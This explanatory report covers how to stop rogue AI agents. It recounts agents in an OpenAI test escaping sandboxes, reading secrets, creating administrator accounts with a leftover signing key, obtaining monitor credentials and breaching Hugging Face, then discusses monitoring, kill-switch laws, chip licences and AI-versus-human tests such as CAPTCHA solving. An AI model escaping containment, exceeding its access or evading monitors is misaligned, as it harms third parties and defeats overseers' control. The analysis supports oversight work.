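Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June the monitoring worked and the responders identified the right test, so the response failed at the decision to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

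On 5 July, OpenAI intervened in the wrong place. It removed a compromised server and the credentials that agents had used on it, but then resumed the tests with agents that still had the same reasons to cheat. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July.

On 19 July, the first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. An agent acting every ten seconds would take about 2,000 actions in that time. The agents read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar data) from a store in OpenAI's cloud, took control of the machine beneath one of their sandboxes, and created an administrator account. Some of them ran on a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. They had found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make new administrator credentials. Withdrawing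 old credentials achieves little if agents can still make new ones, so responders also have to replace the key.

Finding everything took much longer than stopping the first runs. In the early hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 folders that had served as message boards. By 23 July they believed they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 29 July they found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family, still running with little traffic.

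Stopping the agents inside OpenAI would not have removed what they had left elsewhere. During the attack, one agent had installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Once the agents were stopped, the program would have received no new commands, but it would have kept checking until Hugging Face found it or restarted the machine.

### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

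OpenAI has since reversed the default that let the run continue on 27 June. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

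If 1,200 agents each act every ten seconds, they take 1,200 × 6 × 30 = 216,000 actions before the half-hour deadline. That overstates the July case, since the 1,200 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted were spread over several days. But there can also be a delay before the half hour starts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, so the whole process could take an hour, enough time for 432,000 actions at the same rate.

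The rule leads to more unnecessary pauses but fewer missed intrusions. If a needless pause sets research back one day and an unstopped intrusion sets it back 500, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.2 per cent. The calculation assumes that people treat every alarm with the same care, which becomes difficult if 499 in 500 are false.

Responders also need to agree on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June they had an innocent-sounding explanation, since agents do scan networks in hacking tests. Under the new rule, someone could make the same mistake and dismiss a correct alarm because its cause seemed familiar. A stricter version would require responders to show that the activity had stayed inside its permitted area before dismissing an alarm.

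OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside investigator has confirmed this, and OpenAI improved its ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. The claim also covers only the alert, and in June people who were paged let the run continue. Besides the delays caused by pauses, the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use to generate text.

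Engineers at OpenAI are building tools that let responders halt all tests or all agents of a given type in one step. They also plan to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown, and that its end goal was fully autonomous procedures for severe cases. An automatic stop that took one second would limit 1,200 agents to about 120 actions in total. It would also stop useful work on every false alarm, because nobody would check the alarm first.

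In an August statement on the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected, because detection after the fact would not be enough. The NCSC's interim advice recommends several layers of isolation, since agents may find weaknesses in any one layer. According to Turner, the advice grades network restrictions on four levels, from letting an agent connect to anything to giving it no outside connection and running its model on site. The highest level greatly limits what an agent could do during a 30-minute delay.

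### Chips that need a licence

Every shutdown method so far depends on someone who owns or manages the machines and wants to stop them. A government may face an owner who refuses, or may not know where the machines are. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into AI chips. A small protected part of the chip would check for a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If nobody renewed the licence, the chip would stop working or run at reduced performance. The think tank was largely concerned with enforcing export controls. It noted that many chips already contain much of the necessary security hardware.

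The licence works like the dead man's switch that Petrie proposed, and it also depends on whoever holds the signing keys. When a licence expires, it stops everything the chip runs, which could include a hospital's scheduling program as well as a dangerous copy of an agent. Chips bought before the scheme began would keep working without a licence.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the leading AI chips, rejects such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors. He argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would help hackers and hostile governments. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He considers a phone's remote-wipe feature different because the owner chooses to use it.

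A manufacturer also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid a chip that another government could disable, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. A quorum of key holders would make misuse harder, and publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws, but a hardware flaw could be impossible to repair once millions of chips were in use. The case for licences is strongest where an owner can't or won't stop a system by other means, because a cooperative owner has faster switches.

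NVIDIA's own Sentry design would be more precise than a licence because it is meant to isolate a single agent from outside the agent's computer. But it would not affect a copy in a building whose owner had not installed Sentry.

### Stopping a system worldwide

If copies of a dangerous system had spread to machines in many countries, no single owner could stop them all. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures. He chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

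One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground. It can damage electronics and power lines over a very large area, and would also damage the equipment that hospitals, water companies and emergency services rely on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. Shielded data centres and those outside the area could keep running, so a pulse over one continent would not stop copies on another.

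Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it can't be done from one central place. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks and was designed to send traffic around a break. A shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries and phone calls, and governments and engineers would lose their means of coordinating a response. The machines would still have power, so a copy in a large data centre could keep working inside it and might spread again when the connections came back.

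Vermeer's third measure is to deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system, for example to find and remove its copies or to compete with them for computing power. This could be far more selective than a pulse or a shutdown. However, the tools would need access to many computers that belong to other people, and would have to spread much as the rogue system had. If they misidentified their targets, they would destroy legitimate software, and their makers would need a way to stop them too.

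All three assume that the government knows what it is fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. A key need in the exercise was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

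The Hugging Face case was far easier, with one developer, one main victim and detailed records. Even so, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Investigators made the connection partly because credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information. If a government could trace an attack to its operator in an hour, it might be able to ask for an ordinary stop without considering the extreme measures.

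### When the layers fail together

An operator can install several switches in case one fails. Suppose it can halt an agent through the harness, the credentials or the network, and each of these fails one time in ten. All three would fail together in one emergency in a thousand (0.1³) if the failures were independent, but in one in ten if they always had the same cause, in which case the second and third switches would add no protection.

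In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked whether different methods of aligning AI systems would fail under the same conditions. Several methods give much better protection than one only if their weaknesses differ. The same is true of methods for stopping an agent.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes, and usually a small shared cause matters most. Suppose that in 2 per cent of emergencies an agent holds an administrator's password that defeats all three switches. For each switch to fail 10 per cent of the time overall, it must fail in about 8.2 per cent of the remaining emergencies. The chance that all three fail is then:

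0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about one in 49 instead of one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared password. If engineers made the network switch perfect except in those emergencies, the chance of a complete failure would drop only from 2.05 to 2 per cent. Halving the chance that an agent gets the password would cut it to about 1.1 per cent.

At OpenAI, the shared software server was a common cause of this kind. It gave separate agents a place to communicate and a way around the network restrictions, and many workloads used the same credential for it. On 19 July, agents that had escaped their sandboxes read secrets that included the security monitoring tool's credentials, which gave them some access to the system meant to detect them. OpenAI now calls for overlapping, independent controls and has removed the server from this research environment.

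Several ways of stopping a system can also fail together because they depend on the same people. On 27 June, several technical ways to halt the test would have been available, but all of them depended on staff who judged that it could continue. A firm can look for such dependencies by rehearsing a stop with one thing missing each time, such as the login service, the internal network or the engineer who usually does it.

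### Whether "kill switch" is the right name

Some critics think the term does harm. "Switch" suggests a single on-off device in one place, but providers run large models in several data centres at once, and an agent may have work in progress on computers that its operator doesn't control. Managers who believe they have a switch may give an agent more freedom than they otherwise would. They may also neglect to list its credentials and helper programs, then discover during an emergency that the switch ends only one process.

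Defenders of the term can answer that a partial stop may still be worth having. Suppose a cut takes one minute and halts 90 per cent of 1,200 agents, each of which acts every ten seconds. The agents take 7,200 actions in the first minute, and the remaining 120 take 20,880 in the next 29 minutes. The total for the half-hour is 28,080, or 13 per cent of the 216,000 actions the agents would have taken without the cut. The number of actions is only a rough guide to harm, though, because one surviving agent with an administrator's key may do more damage than a hundred without one.

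Something like this partial stop happened during the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. But the remaining agents had the credentials and methods that others had shared, and in the first hour of 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's private source code. Activity on the message board had peaked the day before the runs ended, and it fell sharply towards the end of 13 July.

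## Laws that require an off switch

In July 2026, no US law required OpenAI to be able to stop its agents or set out how an official could order it to do so. A month earlier, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department had issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. Export law controls who may receive a product and was not written to stop disobedient AI systems. Legislators in Washington and officials in California have since proposed off switches designed for that purpose.

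### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that give outsiders access to such a system, or to a product containing one, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

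The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring each company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), adds the ability to throttle a system, meaning to slow it or limit its use. Under the bill itself, the department only has to *consider* requiring throttling, along with disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A company might therefore comply with a switch that had no setting between suspending individual users and cutting off everybody. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, so companies could be required to have a switch three months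 before they get advice on how to build one.

The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of incident count:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
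- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover a buying agent that chased low prices when its owner wanted reliable deliveries. The bill limits the effect of such a reading mainly by requiring the order to be proportionate to the incident. But the department could not act on even a convincing warning until an incident had occurred.

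It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its sponsors cite as a reason to pass the bill. OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". But it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their test environment. Congress could settle this by specifying that the exception ends as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

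A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would have no direct access to the company's servers, so the company's own staff would have to carry out the shutdown. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines could equal a year's revenue from AI.

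The bill requires no test of the switch before an emergency. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. If a switch failed during an intrusion, the company could repair it within that time and argue that it had never broken the law.

The bill lapses on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### A switch that stays with the company

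Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it with the developers. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection defeats. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill's merits.

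Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's thresholds would resolve most of this concern, because few medical programs cost $100 million in computing power to develop. A prescription program that relied on a covered model would still stop working when the model was shut down. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

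The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop a dangerous training run before anyone had bought access to the model.

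Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting a different bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In mid-November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

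On 18 September 2026 Newsom reopened the question by signing *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order does not itself require any company to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It gave a state agency until 16 November to report on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One was a kill switch for "frontier models", the most advanced ones, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it worked. SB 1047's critics could still object that the order singles out the most advanced models regardless of their use, but continual verification responds to the worry about false security.

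The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state should also be able to order a shutdown itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describe a power that differs from the federal bill in several ways:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | An incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
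| Deadline for companies to report incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| How far an order may go | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| When an order ends | No rule | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Who checks the switch | The department, after an order | Independent organisations, at regular intervals |

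The reporting deadline matters because officials can't respond to an incident until they hear about it. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 129,600 actions in 15 days and 17,280 in 48 hours. Even 48 hours is far too long to wait for a first response, so the company has to be the first to stop the system. CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system.

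California's plan also covers more of what keeps an agent running. Al Bayan reports that companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent tests would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers can get firmer evidence from measurements that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as how long the company takes to cut off its servers or withdraw every credential.

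Auditors also need to be willing to fail a company that pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors, so that a company could not choose who checks its switch.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Al Bayan reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with them on it. Testing would take longer to arrange, because Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for independent organisations to apply for approval.

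### Europe's stop button and the Seoul promises

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to let the person overseeing one interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state (Article 14). High-risk uses include sorting job applications and running critical infrastructure. The overseer may press the button without waiting for an official or for an incident that meets a legal definition. Stopping a machine halfway through a task can be dangerous. The EU law addresses this by requiring a safe state, while the US bill leaves it to the department's discretion.

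Whether Article 14 applies depends on how a system is used, so a very capable model that does ordinary office work may not be covered. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed an amendment that would write an AI kill switch into law. The amendment can bind companies only if Parliament passes both it and the bill it amends.

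Newspapers also used the term "kill switch" for promises that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A company could keep these promises without having any way to stop a model already in use. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, and there is no penalty for breaking the agreement.

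### Who should hold the power

A company can usually stop its own system faster than a government can, because it has the staff, records and controls, but it may also have a reason to wait. Suppose a day's halt would cost a company $50 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its agents are about to do $2 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of that in compensation, carrying on would cost it $10 million on average, which is $40 million less than halting.

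An official has the opposite bias. Voters will blame her if she ignores a warning and a disaster follows, but a needless stop costs her department almost nothing. If the halt in this example also cost the company's customers $200 million, it would do more harm than good on average, but she might still order it.

Supporters of the US bill argue that somebody outside the company should at least have clear authority to act. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. A statute can also settle whom to notify, which records to keep and how to appeal before an attack happens.

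Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the shutdown power would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill immediately to deal with intrusions, and far more likely that officials would misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His point about speed is strong for attacks that take minutes, but weaker when an attack lasts for days or a company knows about the danger and refuses to act. The official standard would be worth meeting if it included a demanding test, but the federal bill contains none.

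The same article reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the incident helped the sponsors promote a text that already existed.

A stronger objection is that a government could abuse a shutdown order to punish a company that had criticised it or to favour a rival. The bill requires the department to explain each order to Congress, and a company can challenge one before a federal appeals court. But if the company first asks the department to reconsider, the order stays in force while it waits up to five days for an answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The bill does not require the department to lift an order when the danger has passed. California's proposals on this point would be easy to add to the bill.

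A shutdown would also disrupt businesses that depend on the model. To address this, the bill would have the department consider backups, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule. An earlier version would keep a hospital's scheduling program running only if the hospital had tried that version beforehand. It would also give little protection if it had the same fault as the model officials stopped.

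Attackers might also try to use the switch. Since the bill creates no central shutdown control, nobody could turn off every covered model by breaking into one government computer. But an attacker could still break into a company's shutdown controls or send it a forged government order. The bill does not say how a company should check that an order is genuine. The department could solve this with digital signatures and a published list of the officials allowed to issue orders, and it would need to do so before the first emergency.

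### Models that an order cannot reach

A shutdown order works through a company that controls the model, so it does not reach copies of published weights on other people's machines. A small firm that runs such a copy may earn far less than $500 million from it, so the US bill would not cover the firm. When the department revises the bill's definitions, it must consider how developers release their weights. The new definitions might bring more firms under the law, but they would not help officials find a copy on a private machine. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledge how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers.

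Lieu answers that the immediate danger comes from models that companies keep to themselves. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he says that advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without permission. The July attack supports him, because OpenAI controlled the machines that ran its agents' models. His answer will weaken if published models catch up, so officials who relied on it would need to keep checking how far behind those models are.

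The bill could also be difficult to enforce abroad. A foreign company that earns enough from a hosted service could meet the bill's definition, and the bill allows investigations abroad where other law permits them. A company with US customers and property has a reason to obey, but one with neither could ignore both the order and the fine. Its model would then keep running unless its own government stepped in.

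## Tests that tell an AI system from a person

A shutdown order can't reach a copy of a model on a private machine, but a bank, shop or email service that the copy tries to use can still turn it away. To avoid turning away human customers too, the service has to identify which visitors are AI systems. A clerk at a wholesaler has a similar problem when she tries to work out whether a colleague or an AI agent tripled the firm's purchases.

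### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman she can't see, and tries to tell which is which while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. According to *Who are you?* (2026), his criterion was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with the man. His figure of 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

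Modern versions drop the man and the woman. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the interrogator sees a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other. She writes to both for up to five minutes, then picks the one she thinks is human. If the machine is indistinguishable from a person, she picks it half the time. In the experiment, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers played 1,023 games with a median of eight messages.

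| Machine | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a given character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a given character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this character, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games, so its success depended a good deal on the people who wrote the instructions. Results also varied with the judges. LLaMa in character fooled 65 per cent of the online workers but only 45 per cent of the students, who may have had more in common with the fellow students they were questioning.

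Interrogators still often mistook AI systems for people when they had more time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat of the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

In the five-minute games, most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and experiences, which the models' training data covered extensively. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often. But few did either, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether these approaches helped or whether better interrogators happened to choose them.

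Using a less widely spoken language did little to help judges identify the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish whose organisers had predicted that people would spot the machine. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Machines had more trouble passing as human in speech, at least among the systems that *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested. Listeners judged real English speakers to be human 86.7 per cent of the time, and the best system 37.8 per cent of the time.

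### Clues that people miss

An interrogator may fail to tell two answers apart because they are identical or because the interrogator misses a real difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to distinguish these cases. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed judges one human answer and one AI answer, one after the other, and asked which was which. More than 3,800 people and the models themselves served as judges.

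People scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answer and 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.09 at telling GPT-5's answers from people's. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors told GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3 per cent accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-5's text was more like people's than GPT-4's was, but it still contained most of the clues that a capable judge could use.

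Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a French experiment that suggests AI systems are poor judges of whether a partner is human. Seven language models from about mid-2025 each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner. They accepted 123 of 140 people as human, but also 95 of 98 AI systems. Some of the AI systems had instructions to adopt a believable personality, keep answers short and make occasional typing errors, and the judges caught none of them. Those systems' answers averaged 39 words, compared with 38 for people.

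Length and typing errors were among the clues in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A detector that relies on them may work well on a machine's ordinary text but poorly once someone has told the machine what to change. Newer judges could find subtler clues, but the players can have newer models too.

### The CAPTCHA

A website can't have a person question every visitor, so it uses a computer as the judge. *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (2017) treats this as the main difference between a CAPTCHA and a Turing test, which is judged by a person. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". According to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM, the search engine AltaVista introduced an early version in 1997 that asked visitors to type out blurred, squiggly letters.

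In a typical picture puzzle, the server selects a photograph divided into tiles, and the visitor must click every tile that shows a bus. The browser sends back the positions of the clicks, and the server lets the visitor through if they match the stored answer. Naor had asked for problems that people find easy and programs often fail, and reading distorted letters met that standard for years.

Distorted text no longer reliably tells an AI system from a person. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of puzzle in a simulated browser. The agents could see the page and the result of each click or drag, and they continued until they submitted an answer or ran out of time. Four of the eight transcribed distorted text without error. Other puzzles were harder, especially clicking a series of icons in the right order, where the best agent succeeded only 55.5 per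 cent of the time.

| Agent | Plain puzzles | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Clicks and drags checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

The extra check cut Opus's score on the same eight kinds of puzzle from 88.0 per cent to 23.8 per cent, so the fall in the final column is not explained by the last two columns covering fewer kinds than the first two. The check rejects a correct answer if the record of clicks and drags doesn't show a plausible way of reaching it.

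How well people would have done on these puzzles matters as much as how well the agents did. On *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), a different collection of 20 modern puzzle types, people succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time and every agent tested did much worse.

### What a pass is worth

The evidence that a pass provides depends on a ratio:

chance that a person passes ÷ chance that a machine passes

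A service can multiply the odds that a visitor is a person by this ratio to get the odds for a visitor who passes the test. If people outnumber AI agents by 19 to 1 among all visitors and the ratio is 2, people outnumber agents by 38 to 1 among those who pass. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 19 to 1 and the service has learned nothing, even if the test was difficult and few visitors passed it.

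Here is the ratio for several of the conversation tests. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. In the three-party game, the person passes exactly when the machine fails, so the two percentages add to 100.

| Test | People who passed | Machines that passed | Ratio |
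|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party chat, 15 minutes, ELIZA | 83% | 17% | 4.9 |
| English speech, best system | 86.7% | 37.8% | 2.3 |
| Two-party chat, 5 minutes, GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 1.2 |
| AI judges, AI players | 88% | 97% | 0.9 |
| Three-party chat, 15 minutes, GPT-5 | 41% | 59% | 0.7 |
| Three-party chat, 5 minutes, GPT-4.5 | 27% | 73% | 0.4 |

A ratio well below 1 is still informative. An interrogator who always reversed her verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time. She could not rely on this for long, because the operator could give the model a less convincing persona.

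The ratio is less certain for CAPTCHAs because the human and machine figures come from different puzzles. If people scored 93.3 per cent on the puzzles that Song and colleagues used, the ratio for the best agent would be about 1.04 on plain puzzles. It would be about 2.1 with the check on clicks and drags, if people passed that check just as often.

A service can raise a ratio of 2.1 between human and agent pass rates by requiring visitors to pass three puzzles instead of one. If the results are independent, people pass all three 81 per cent of the time (0.933³) and the agent 9 per cent (0.45³). The ratio rises to about 9, but nearly one person in five fails. If the service instead allows up to three tries and requires only one pass, almost everyone gets through, but the agent also gets through 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.55³), and the ratio drops to 1.2. Adding puzzles doesn't help if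 people and the agent are equally likely to pass each one.

### Who gets flagged

Suppose a service has 10,000 visitors, of whom 5 per cent are AI agents. Its test catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people.

| | Visitors | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| People | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |

This test is far better than any in the table of conversations, with a pass ratio of 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5. Yet slightly more than half of the visitors it flags are people, because agents are rare. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, since only 50 of the 9,075 visitors who pass are agents.

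Now suppose the agents improve until they pass as often as people do. The test then flags 25 agents and the same 475 people. Agents make up 5 per cent of the flagged group, the same share as among all visitors, so the test works no better than picking 500 visitors at random.

A second test for flagged visitors can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, both tests flag 405 agents and about 24 people. But the mistakes are often related. Communications of the ACM reports that people who use a private network or clear their browsing data look like machines to many systems, and that puzzles can be especially hard for people with sensory or cognitive impairments. Someone who fails the first test for one of these reasons is likely to fail the second too.

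### Puzzles that somebody else solves

Even if no machine could solve a puzzle, a machine could still send it to a person to solve. Spammers were doing this long before AI agents, using "CAPTCHA farms" where low-paid workers solve puzzles all day. The machine is then as likely to pass as the worker, so a pass doesn't help tell the two apart.

A correct answer shows only that the visitor had access to a person for a few seconds. The service can set a short time limit, but slow readers will be the first to miss it. A small fee would make abuse more expensive but wouldn't show who is paying. A long conversation is harder to hand over than a puzzle, but an agent could get help only with the questions it found difficult.

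The reverse also happens. A customer may solve the puzzle herself and then let her agent do the shopping, so the service is dealing with an AI system after testing a person.

### Watching how a visitor answers

Correct answers no longer separate people from machines very well, so some researchers look at how the visitor reached them. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two picture CAPTCHAs, the people's and agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable, but the two groups differed in the order in which they clicked the tiles, how often they changed direction across the grid and whether they selected too many tiles.

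The full set had 30 short tasks, most of them from experimental psychology. In one, the participant draws cards from four decks with different risks. Two people with the same winnings may have played quite differently, for example by staying with a deck after a win or switching after a loss. Psychologists have measured such habits for decades.

Agents matched people's scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a classifier that used only the scores did little better than chance. Given one random person and one random agent, it would rank the person as more human about 55 per cent of the time. With the behavioural features, that figure rose to 88 per cent.

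Some of the difference may come from the harness rather than the model. The agents received screenshots and returned instructions such as the position of a tile, which a separate program turned into clicks. A harness that used continuous video and moved the pointer differently might change the features even with the same model. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at Padua University, told Communications of the ACM that AI can already imitate people's natural keyboard and mouse movements.

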